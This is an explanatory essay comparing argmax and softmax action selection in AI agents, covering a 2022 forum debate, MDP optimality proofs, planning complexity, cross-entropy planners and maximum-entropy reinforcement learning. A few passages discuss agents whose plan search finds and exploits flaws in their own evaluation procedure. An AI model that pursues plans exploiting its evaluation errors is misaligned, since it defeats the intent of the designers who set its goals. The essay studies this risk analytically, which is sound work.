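# Argmax or softmax: how capable AI agents need to choose their actions

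## The question, and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent with several options usually gives each one a score, and then needs a rule for turning the scores into a choice. For example, a delivery robot at a junction with three routes to the same customer might score the main road at 10, the canal path at 9 and the hill track at 8.1. Under argmax selection (also called greedy selection), the robot takes the option with the highest score, so it always chooses the main road. Under softmax selection (also called Boltzmann selection), it picks an option at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked. On one common setting, it would choose the main road about 66% of the time, the canal path 24% and the hill track 10%.

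Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about which rule a highly capable agent needs. Some think that an agent without argmax will lose to one that has it. Others think that argmax is close to useless outside toy problems, and that a softer, partly random choice is the correct response to an uncertain world.

### The vocabulary, at one junction

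The robot's *state* is the part of its situation that affects what happens next: which junction it has reached, how much battery it has left and what the traffic is like. An *action* is one move from that state. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after an action; here it gets 10 on delivery and nothing before that. The main road delivers in one move, the canal path in two and the hill track in three. A *discount factor* makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, each extra move reduces the reward's value by a tenth, which gives the three routes their scores of 10, 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

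Scores of this kind are *Q-values*. A Q-value is the expected total discounted future reward of taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A *plan* is a whole sequence of actions that the agent settles on before the first move. If the robot finds the canal path flooded, a policy still gives it an action, but a plan may not. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. For twenty junctions with three exits each, there are about 3.5 billion.

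Softmax gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(b)/\alpha)}$$

where the sum runs over all the available actions and α is the *temperature*, the number that sets how random the choice is. As α goes to 0, softmax becomes argmax. *Entropy* measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are. Its formula is −Σ p ln p, which comes to 0 for a certain choice and, with three options, to about 1.10 for an even one. (A later section derives the softmax rule from a goal that contains entropy; here it is just a formula.)

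| Rule | Main road (10) | Canal path (9) | Hill track (8.1) | Entropy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10.00 |
| Softmax, α = 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 0.09 | 9.98 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 65.9% | 24.2% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 9.57 |
| Softmax, α = 5 | 40.0% | 32.7% | 27.3% | 1.09 | 9.15 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores relative to α. Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of the probabilities in the table, while multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing α by 10. So you can predict very little about an agent's choices from the fact that it uses softmax unless you also know the temperature and the size of the gaps. At α = 0.25 the robot is, for most purposes, an argmax agent, though on rare occasions it picks a lower-scoring action.

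The averages in the last column are calculated as if the scores were correct. On that assumption softmax does worse than argmax, since every row below the first has a lower average. Most of the argument is about what happens when the scores are wrong.

### The exchange of late 2022

The dispute was sharpest in the comments on "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs", an essay by Alex Turner and Garrett Baker on the forum LessWrong. The essay attacked an idealised picture of agency in which the agent considers every possible plan, predicts and evaluates the consequences of each, and executes the plan it rates highest. Turner and Baker mainly objected that this is unsafe, because an evaluation procedure has flaws and a search through every plan will find them. That part of the argument comes up again in the discussion of agents with flawed goals.

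Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised a different consideration, competition. If one developer builds an AI that doesn't use argmax, "or do its best to approximate argmax", and another builds one that does, the first AI "will lose a fair fight", Dai wrote. By a fair fight he meant something like economic competition starting from equal capabilities and resources. He concluded only that it would be nice if alignment didn't require giving up argmax. The worry is that if the safe design is also the weaker one, developers who skip safety will take over the market. Dai made his point in a single sentence and gave no argument that argmax performs better.

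Turner thought this was backwards. He argued that an agent that searches all plans uses computation on the search, and then more on hardening its own evaluations against whatever the search finds. A sensible agent gets more out of the same computation by closing off large parts of the search space and deciding what to think about next and for how long.

Dai then asked whether such an agent is still doing argmax over the plans it hasn't closed off, and suggested that he and Turner might disagree only about presentation. Turner granted that he had mainly been criticizing argmax over the *whole* plan space, but he wouldn't accept "restricted argmax" as a description of ordinary planning. He said that in most planning sessions he considers three plans at most, and that the important part of planning happens earlier, when his habits and his model of the world bring those plans to mind.

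Turner seems right about where the work happens. But his answer weakens Dai's claim less than it first appears to, because Dai allows for approximation in a parenthesis. An agent that thinks up three good plans and takes the best might well count as doing its best to approximate argmax. Almost any competent planner might count, though, in which case the claim that argmax wins means little more than that good planners beat bad ones. The claim has content only if someone specifies what the rival agent does instead.

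A third commenter, apparently Jacob Cannell, did name an alternative to argmax, which he thought "mostly worthless for real world planning". He wrote that useful general AI will not use argmax because uncertainty about the future grows exponentially with time. Some of this uncertainty comes from the approximations that any real computation has to make, and some from physics itself. It carries over into the agent's estimates of how good future states are, so if the agent takes the top estimate, "you are just selecting for noise". He thought the correct way to handle uncertainty looks more like softmax or *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their Q-values. Its training objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

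He added that softer methods lead naturally to *empowerment*, which is the best clue that he was probably Cannell. A comment of 19 November 2022 under Turner and Baker's essay links to Cannell's own essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). The same thesis, that empowerment emerges in long-term planning from compounding model uncertainty, appears in a comment under *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*.

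*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) had already defined empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel, which is roughly the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. Cannell prefers to measure the effect on later states of the world, since an agent that only counts its own sensations could score well by standing in front of a mirror. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022) loosely describes empowerment as "having lots of options in the future". If the robot's three moves reliably lead to three different places, its empowerment one move ahead is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In a dead end where every move leaves it in the same spot, its empowerment is zero.

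In his essay, Cannell argues for empowerment mostly on the grounds that having options first is useful for nearly any long-term goal. That argument doesn't depend on softmax, because an argmax agent with a long horizon would also collect options if they helped. He also concedes that nobody can compute empowerment exactly over long horizons, so a practical agent would have to approximate it, just as it would have to approximate argmax.

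### Four claims to check

The exchange went quickly, and each side leaned on claims that one can test separately.

Dai's argument requires that an agent can compute argmax, or approximate it closely enough to gain an advantage over softmax. Nobody in the thread defended literal search through all plans as a practical method. But Turner's point about wasted computation doesn't favor softmax, because the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula runs over every option. An agent that applies softmax to whole plans therefore seems to have just as many plans to score. In another forum debate, one participant described an agent that applies softmax to entire future histories, and another raised Turner's complaint against it. The defender replied that the agent didn't need brute-force search. If its model of the world is a network of linked variables without loops, a standard algorithm called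 belief propagation can compute the sum in a manageable time. This reply works for such models, but it leaves open whether the world fits one.

The third commenter also claims that argmax selects for noise. Suppose all three routes are really worth 9, and the robot's estimates of 10, 9 and 8.1 differ only by luck. The robot takes the main road expecting 10 and gets 9. This is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest noisy estimate is, on average, worse than estimated. But the robot lost nothing by choosing the main road, because the other routes were no better. To support the commenter's argument, the noise would have to lead to a worse choice, not just an inflated estimate.

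It also depends on softmax handling uncertainty, and the formula gives some reason to doubt this because it has no term for the uncertainty in a score. A score of 10 give or take 0.1 and a score of 10 give or take 5 both enter as 10 and produce the same probabilities. For softmax to respond to uncertainty, somebody has to set the temperature by it or build it into the scores beforehand. Perhaps the better soft methods do one of these things, but calling a method softmax doesn't guarantee that it does.

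The last claim is about performance. If agents built with soft methods do as well as agents built with hard ones on the same computation and data, Dai's worry about competition mostly goes away, regardless of the theory. Whether they do is a question for experiments, and the answer could easily differ between a walking robot, a card game and a language model that writes software.

### Where the choice can be hard or soft

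"Argmax or softmax" sounds like one decision about an agent. There are at least four, and a designer can make them separately.

The *training objective* comes first. A designer can train the robot for reward alone, in which case always taking the main road is best and earns 10. Or the designer can use a maximum-entropy objective, which is expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, summed over all steps. With α = 1, always taking the main road still scores 10, but the softmax policy scores 10.42 (9.57 from reward and 0.85 from entropy) because this objective also rewards randomness.

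In the *value update* during training, the robot works out what each state is worth so that it can score the moves that lead there. Suppose the robot follows the softmax policy with α = 1. A hard update sets the junction's value to the average score, 9.57. A soft update adds the entropy term, giving 10.42. After the discount, a move to the junction scores 8.61 with the hard update and 9.38 with the soft one. Soft updates therefore favour states where the robot has several decent options, which may be part of what the third commenter had in mind about empowerment. The match is loose, however, because three moves that all end in the same ditch can get the full entropy bonus even though their empowerment is zero.

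After training, the operator has to decide how the robot chooses the *action taken in deployment*. The trained policy gives the main road a probability of 66%. The operator can let the robot draw from the policy's probabilities or, even if training involved randomness, have it take the most probable action every time.

Finally, an agent can *select among whole plans*. Best-of-N does this by drawing N candidates from a policy and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. The robot might draw five complete routes from its soft policy and score each in a simulator. Every draw is soft, but the final pick is an argmax. If the simulator agrees with the original scores, this removes nearly all of the randomness, because the robot takes the main road whenever at least one of the five draws is the main road, which happens 99.5% of the time.

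The level at which the hard choice happens can matter a great deal. Another commenter under Turner and Baker's essay imagined using GPT-3, a language model, to get an essay of 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) in praise of some company. Having the model write it one token at a time, as usual, should give something readable. He expected that searching over whole essays for the best-scoring one would tend to give the word "good" repeated for 600 tokens. He reported no experiment, but he had a good reason for his guess. The model learned to judge the next token in natural text, and a search over entire essays takes it far outside anything it has learned to judge.

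Dai and Turner were arguing about how to choose among whole plans. The third commenter answered them with soft actor-critic, a method for training an agent with a soft objective and soft value updates. An agent trained this way can still act greedily, or work under a planner that picks the top-scoring plan. Better results from soft actor-critic on a walking robot would therefore barely affect Dai's claim about plans. Turner's argument against searching every plan also gives him no reason to choose randomly among the three he does consider.

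## What exact argmax guarantees, and why it cannot be computed for real problems

Dai gave no argument that argmax performs better than its rivals, but a proof exists for one class of problems, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows its current state doesn't need to remember earlier ones. The delivery robot and its three routes are a very small example.

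### Why a greedy policy is optimal

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The *Bellman optimality equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these values together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

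Q* appears on both sides of the equation, but we can solve for it by *value iteration*. We start by guessing zero for every state and action, put the guess into the right-hand side, get a better guess on the left, and repeat. Each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times what it was.

Suppose roadworks on the main road give the robot an even chance of getting stuck at the junction for a move, after which it chooses again. With γ = 0.9, the scores at the junction develop like this:

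| Sweep | Main road | Canal path | Hill track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.05 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
| Limit | 9.09 | 9.00 | 8.10 |

The first sweep counts only deliveries one move away, so the main road looks best. After the second, the canal path looks best. After the third, the main road looks best again, because getting stuck matters less once the robot has a decent route to fall back on.

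Could the robot do better by mixing routes? It can't, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s,a) \le \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

To turn this into a proof about whole policies, let V*(s) be the largest Q* in state s. For any policy, random or not, let d be the largest amount by which its value exceeds V* in any state. The policy's value in a state is the average, over its actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of later rewards. The later rewards are worth at most V* + d, and discounting reduces the extra d to γd. So the policy's value exceeds V* by at most γd in any state, which gives d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d can't be positive, so no policy beats V*.

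The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q*, reaches V* because it puts all its probability on the maximum. It is also deterministic, so every finite, fully observed Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy. An agent that has Q* can therefore act optimally just by choosing greedily, as *Error whitening* (2026) notes in a short introduction to reinforcement learning. In the roadworks example, a robot that always tries the main road earns 9.09 on average, while one that tosses a coin between the main road and the canal path whenever it is at the junction earns 9.03.

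The theorem shows that randomness is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that randomness is harmful. *From Shadow to Light* (2025), a survey of control methods, notes that there may be several optimal policies. If two actions tie for best, choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, works as well as always choosing the same one.

### The assumptions

The proof needs all of the following, and real problems often break several at once.

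- There are finitely many states and actions, so that a top-scoring action exists. Continuous problems need extra conditions.
- The agent sees the whole state. If two junctions look identical to the robot, it can't give each its own best action, and random policies sometimes win.
- The transition probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent follows. Roads behave this way, but an opponent who studies the robot's habits doesn't.
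- The goal is expected discounted reward and nothing else. With an entropy bonus in the objective, the softmax robot came out ahead.
- The Q-values are exact.

An optimal deterministic policy exists whether or not anyone knows the dynamics, but calculating it in advance requires knowing them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes the field as mainly concerned with agents that lack this knowledge and have to get it by interacting with their environment. When such an agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

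### What the exact answer costs

The obvious way to find the best plan is to score every possible plan. With 10 actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a computer that scored a billion per second would need about 3,200 years.

The problem is easier than this count suggests, because value iteration doesn't list plans. With 1,000 states, its 20 sweeps need at most 20 × 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 200 million multiplications to find the best action for every state and every number of steps remaining. A laptop can do that in about a second.

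Suppose the robot's state includes 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a given street is blocked or a given customer is at home. Then there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for even one sweep.

Complexity theory makes this more precise by sorting problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with problem size. *P* contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of their description. *NP* contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and *PSPACE* contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most researchers believe that the complete problems of NP and PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

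Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis placed Markov decision processes on this scale in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987):

| What the agent observes | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |

The fully observed problem can be solved in polynomial time, but it is P-complete, so splitting the work among many processors most likely won't speed it up dramatically. It will if the dynamics are deterministic. An agent that observes nothing has to commit to a fixed sequence of actions, called a plan here. When the dynamics are random, finding the best plan is probably harder than finding the best policy for an agent that observes the state, even though the policy is more useful.

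Partial observation makes the problem harder because a good choice can depend on everything the agent has done and seen. With 10 actions and 5 possible observations at each step, there are about 10³⁴ possible histories after 20 steps. If the agent has no deadline, whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999, and *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports the result for all the main ways of adding up rewards.

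This is less of a problem when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.9, everything after the hundredth step can contribute at most about 0.003% of the largest possible total, so a planner that optimizes only the first hundred steps gets very close to the optimum, but that finite problem is still hard.

All these results depend on how the problem is written down. For the robot with 100 yes-or-no facts, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of a table with 10³⁰ rows, but a person could describe the same robot in a few pages. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves, without relying on any unproved assumption about complexity classes, that finding the optimal policy takes more than polynomial time for some very compact descriptions. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues catalogued the variants in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision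 Process Problems* and found complexity classes ranging from very easy, highly parallel problems up to exponential space.

These worst-case results rule out a general method that is always exact and always fast. A particular warehouse's problem may have enough structure to be easy, but an AI that acts in the open world can't count on that.

### How systems approximate the maximum

Practical systems mostly score a small number of candidates and keep the best. When actions are continuous, like the forces in a robot arm, a popular way to choose the candidates is the *cross-entropy method*. Robot planners usually combine it with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after a sequence of actions. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), the procedure runs as follows:

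1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Use the world model to predict the outcome of each and give it a cost.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, the *elites*.
4. Move the distribution to the mean and spread of the elites.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds, then take the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

The planner therefore scores 9,000 sequences in total. The cost in step 2 is often a distance. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, measured in the model's internal representation.

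The settings vary widely. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) keeps 10 elites out of 300 candidates in each of 15 rounds, then executes the first action of the best sequence. For a navigation task, it assumes the robot travels in a straight line. This leaves a single action to search for, and one round of 120 candidates is enough.

The method is meant to find the argmax but can miss it. Suppose a plan consists of one number, the best value is 5, and the planner keeps the top tenth of a very large sample each round. The mean of the distribution moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 2.48, 2.77 and 2.90, but its spread shrinks by more than half every round, so the search stalls near 2.98 and never reaches 5. A better starting point helps. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for controlling robot hands and grippers, starts from a Gaussian fitted to actions in its training data. It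 also executes only the first part of each plan before planning again from new observations. No starting point removes the problem of size, though, and *LeWorldModel* warns that the method gets harder to apply as the action space grows.

Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong objective. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that look five steps ahead and prefer whichever action sequence gets closest to a target. They replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, so every prediction was exact. Success on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%.

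The problem was the score, since reaching a goal sometimes requires moving away from it first, for example to get a gripper into position. The Bellman equation avoids this by giving each state its true long-run value, but a planner with a short horizon has to use a substitute that takes less computation. For distant goals, extending the imagined sequence all the way to the goal raised success from 23% to 47%, while replanning after each new observation raised it only to 30%.

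A trained policy can also propose the candidates. Alrasheed and colleagues took a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and used the world model to choose among eight of the network's proposals. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. Such a small search helped because the proposals were already good.

A network can also learn to do the maximising. *Q-learning* estimates Q-values by applying the Bellman equation to experience, so it has to find a maximum at every update. *Q-Learning in enormous action spaces via amortized approximate maximization* (2020) replaces the exact maximum with the best of several actions drawn from a proposal distribution, which is trained to find good actions.

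*Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) compared versions of a similar method. Performance improved when the method sampled 1,000 actions instead of 2. With only 2 samples, drawing one from a trained argmax predictor worked significantly better than drawing both at random. This advantage was larger in more complex action spaces, which had up to six dimensions.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

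The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two ingredients in these systems *direct* and *amortised* optimisers. A direct optimiser searches for the best response when the situation arises, so more computation lets it search more widely or deeply. An amortised optimiser does the heavy computation beforehand by learning a function from situations to good responses. When it has to act, it only evaluates that function. The cross-entropy method is direct, and a trained policy network is amortised. Go programs that use networks to guide a tree search combine the two.

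Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on its amortised part, because that part takes much less compute to run. He also wrote that good planning algorithms for continuous actions didn't really exist yet. That claim is harder to defend now that several robotics groups plan over continuous actions, though the results of Alrasheed and colleagues give some idea of how short the planning range still is.

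He argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the true optimum, while an amortised one only gets as good as its training data allow. One reader objected that a reinforcement learner could use unlimited computation to generate unlimited experience. The objection seems right for an agent that can practise in a good simulator, but much less so for a network trained on a fixed collection of human text.

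Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, for partially observed problems, an optimal policy most likely can't be run efficiently, even after an arbitrary amount of precomputation. So although developers can move some of the computation for argmax from deployment to training, no amount of training will probably make a network that is small enough to run quickly exactly optimal on all such problems.

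### Whether the cost favours softmax

Exact argmax over plans is infeasible in general, and the commenter, apparently Cannell, gave inefficiency as one reason why useful AI won't be built from argmax. This isn't a reason for an agent to use softmax instead, because the sum in the softmax formula runs over the same 10²⁰ plans.

Some sampling methods let the agent draw a plan without computing the sum, by moving from plan to plan and comparing two at a time, but they can take an enormously long time to find the good plans. In general, no method can sample from softmax quickly unless argmax can also be computed quickly. Suppose one plan scores 10 and all the others score 0. At α = 0.15, softmax misses the best plan only about once in a billion draws, so anyone who could sample from it quickly could also find the best plan quickly.

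Sampling from softmax may be easier at a higher temperature, but the sampled plan is much less useful. At α = 1, the best plan has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ because there are so many bad plans. Softmax over every possible plan can therefore amount to choosing a bad one, even though softmax over three routes is only mildly random.

The softmax sum is sometimes harder to compute than the maximum. Standard algorithms quickly find the best way to assign 100 robots to 100 parcels, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact softmax sum over all the assignments. But in small, fully observed decision processes, both rules take little computation, since a sweep through the states can add up exponentials about as easily as it can take a maximum.

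Having to approximate is no reason to prefer either argmax or softmax. A planner that has drawn and scored 300 candidates can execute the best one, or it can apply softmax to the scores, which also requires computing 300 exponentials. The cross-entropy method samples at random throughout, but it is still a way to find a maximum. Any advantage of softmax must therefore come from how it handles uncertain scores.

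### Whether picking from a shortlist is still argmax

If every real planner considers only a few candidate plans, it matters whether choosing among them is still argmax, as Dai asked. His question was about safety as well as terminology. He thought that an agent with a shortlist still runs some risk of finding a plan that exploits errors in the agent's evaluation, and he pointed out that people fall into cults and crazy ideologies even though they consider few plans.

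Turner accepted that the risk exists but thought it small for an agent that understands its own weaknesses, because such an agent would avoid thinking about plans likely to exploit them.

Other commenters disagreed about whether argmax is a fair description of planning. One thought that human brains do, more or less, choose plans by how well they score on an internal evaluation. Another thought that code that samples from a model of plausible plans is very different from code that searches for the top-scoring input. A third observed that one can describe any function as a search by giving its actual output a score of 1 and everything else 0.

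Turner and Dai hardly disagree about the final step. In a note added to the essay on 26 December 2022, Turner gave the example of considering five plans for a day with his brother and choosing the one that sounds most fun. He had no objection to this, and objected instead to an agent whose *only* goal is to find whatever plan it would rate highest. Choosing the top plan out of five is argmax by the definition used here, but it is far from argmax over all possible plans.

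If the plans an agent thinks of vary in quality along a bell curve, and the agent judges them without error, the best of 3 is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of 300 is 2.88 better. So an agent whose typical plan is two standard deviations better than a rival's can look at 3 plans and do about as well as the rival does with 300. This supports Turner's view that most of the work of finding a good plan happens before the agent chooses. But if the rival's typical plan is just as good as the agent's, the rival's best of 300 will be about two standard deviations better on average than the agent's best of 3, as Dai would expect, provided that the rival's scores are accurate.

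## Softmax choice and the maximum-entropy objective

An agent that chooses by softmax gives up some expected score, but it exactly maximizes expected score plus a bonus for spreading probability across actions.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose an agent has to set a probability p(a) for each of its options, and it aims for the largest expected score plus α times entropy:

$$J(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

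Write π(a) for the softmax probabilities and Z for the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. Taking logarithms of that formula gives Q(a) = α ln π(a) + α ln Z. Putting this into J leaves

$$J(p) = \alpha \ln Z \;-\; \alpha \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The sum on the right is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) of p from π, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p and π are identical and positive otherwise. So J is largest when p is the softmax distribution, and for any other p it is lower by α times the KL divergence of p from softmax.

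The objective's maximum value, α ln Z, is called *log-sum-exp*. For the delivery robot at α = 1, it is ln(e¹⁰ + e⁹ + e^8.1) = 10.42, the sum of 9.57 from reward and 0.85 from entropy. With n options, log-sum-exp is at least the top score and at most α ln n above it. It is a soft version of the maximum, whereas softmax, despite its name, is a soft version of argmax.

The derivation assumes the entropy bonus without justifying it. An operator who cares only about the score should see no benefit that makes up for the lost score.

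### What softmax costs when the scores are right

Take three options with correct scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Argmax always gets 1.0. Softmax falls short of that by an amount that depends on the temperature:

| α | Best (1.0) | Second (0.9) | Third (0) | Expected loss | Ceiling, α ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% | 0.027 | 0.11 |
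| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0 | 0.000005 | 0.011 |

The ceiling in the last column follows from the derivation. Argmax has zero entropy, so its value on the combined goal is just the top score. Softmax maximizes the combined goal, so its value is at least as high. The expected score it loses relative to argmax is therefore no more than its entropy bonus, which is at most α ln n.

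At α = 0.1 the agent picks the second option more than a quarter of the time but loses only 0.027, because the second option is nearly as good as the first. Under softmax, the agent rarely picks options that are much worse, and it loses little by picking ones that are slightly worse. With only two options, the loss peaks at about 0.28α, when the gap between their values is about 1.3α.

The number of options matters more than this small example suggests. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the others 0, with α = 0.1. The good action gets a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each bad one gets a weight of 1. With 1,000 bad actions, softmax picks the good one 96% of the time. With a million, it picks the good one about 2% of the time and loses nearly all of the reward, even though the scores are the same and the agent's estimates of them are exact.

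A lower temperature fixes this. Softmax picks the good action half the time when the temperature α equals the gap divided by the logarithm of the number of bad actions, which is 0.14 for a thousand bad actions and 0.072 for a million. So the temperature only has to fall slowly as the number of bad actions grows.

Softmax also depends on how the designer lists the options. If the robot's map shows the left and right sides of the canal path as two separate routes, both scored at 9, the robot's chance of taking the main road at α = 1 drops from 66% to 53%, while argmax would still choose the main road.

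### Looking several steps ahead

The maximum-entropy objective includes the entropy bonus at every step, and the one-step solution extends to it by working backwards. Once every later state has a value that includes its future entropy bonuses, the current choice is a one-step problem again, so the best policy is a softmax and the value of the state is a log-sum-exp:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{soft}}(s')$$

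$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by log-sum-exp, and the two agree as α goes to 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) states it for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum, and shows that repeated sweeps converge to the solution. The argument is the same as for ordinary value iteration. Changing the Q-values by at most some amount changes their log-sum-exp by at most the same amount, so discounting shrinks the error on every sweep.

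An agent that optimises this objective behaves differently from one that learns ordinary Q-values and then applies softmax to them. Suppose the robot can turn into a lane, where a single route earns a total of 10, or into a square, where three routes earn 9.5 each. There is no discounting, and α = 1.

- With ordinary Q-values, the lane scores 10 and the square 9.5. Softmax picks the lane 62% of the time.
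- With soft Q-values, the lane still scores 10, because a single route offers no entropy. The square scores 9.5 + ln 3 = 10.60. Softmax now picks the lane only 35% of the time.

The second agent seeks out the state that leaves it several acceptable actions, and as a result its average reward is 9.68, compared with 9.81 for the first agent. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that applying softmax to ordinary values, which they call Boltzmann exploration, maximises entropy only at the current step, without trying to reach states where entropy will be high later.

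The second agent takes the lane route with probability 35% and each of the three routes through the square with probability 21.5%, which is exactly what a softmax over the four complete routes gives. Whenever moves have predictable results and there is no discounting, the soft Bellman equation produces a softmax over whole plans without listing them, just as value iteration finds the best plan without listing them. When moves have random results, the agent's behavior no longer matches that softmax, because the agent can spread probability across its actions but can't control their results.

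A maximum-entropy agent can prefer many useless options to a single useful one, because the entropy bonus, unlike empowerment, counts options that accomplish nothing. At α = 0.1, a room with a million buttons that all do nothing has a soft value of 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) = 1.38, while a room with a single button worth 1 has a soft value of 1. An agent choosing between these rooms would go to the useless buttons 98% of the time.

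### How much reward the soft objective can lose

Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, give a general limit. If A is the set of actions and |A| is their number, the policy that is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective loses at most

$$\frac{\alpha \ln |A|}{1-\gamma}$$

of total discounted reward compared with the best possible policy. The proof takes two steps. The soft-optimal policy does at least as well on the combined objective as the reward-optimal one, so its entropy bonus must cover whatever reward it loses. And the bonus is at most α ln|A| per step, which discounting adds up to the expression above.

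With three actions and α = 0.1, the limit on the loss is 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 11 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible totals are 10 and 100, so the loss is at most 11% of the largest total in both cases. With a million actions, the same formula gives 138%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100%.

The limit shrinks only in proportion to α, whereas the true loss in the table above fell about 6,000-fold as α went from 0.1 to 0.01. Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that this faster decline holds in general. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state. For small α, the lost reward behaves like exp(−Δ/α), apart from a factor that grows as a power of 1/α. They also proved a lower limit of the same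 form, so the rate can't be improved.

But that extra factor can be enormous. Its exponent is up to ln|A|/(1 − γ), which is about 230 with ten actions and γ = 0.99. If Δ is 0.1, the exponential doesn't outweigh the factor until α falls to about 0.00004. The actual loss may become tiny long before that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

For Dai's claim about competition, this means that an agent with exact Q-values never gains reward by using softmax, but lowering α can make its loss arbitrarily small. How low α has to be depends on the number of actions and the gaps between their Q-values. A developer who keeps α high for safety might lose a good deal. Keeping it low might make the loss too small for a competitor to notice, but the agent would then be nearly an argmax agent.

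Entropy can still speed up training, even when the designer only wants reward. Cen and colleagues studied *natural policy gradient*, a method that improves a policy in small steps and measures each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. With an entropy bonus and exact values, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum grows like ln(1/ε). Without the bonus, the guarantee they cite for the same method at a fixed step size grows like 1/ε. In a three-action example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, training converged faster at α = 1 than at α = 0.1. But it converges to the optimum of the soft objective, which is further from the reward-optimal policy when α is higher.

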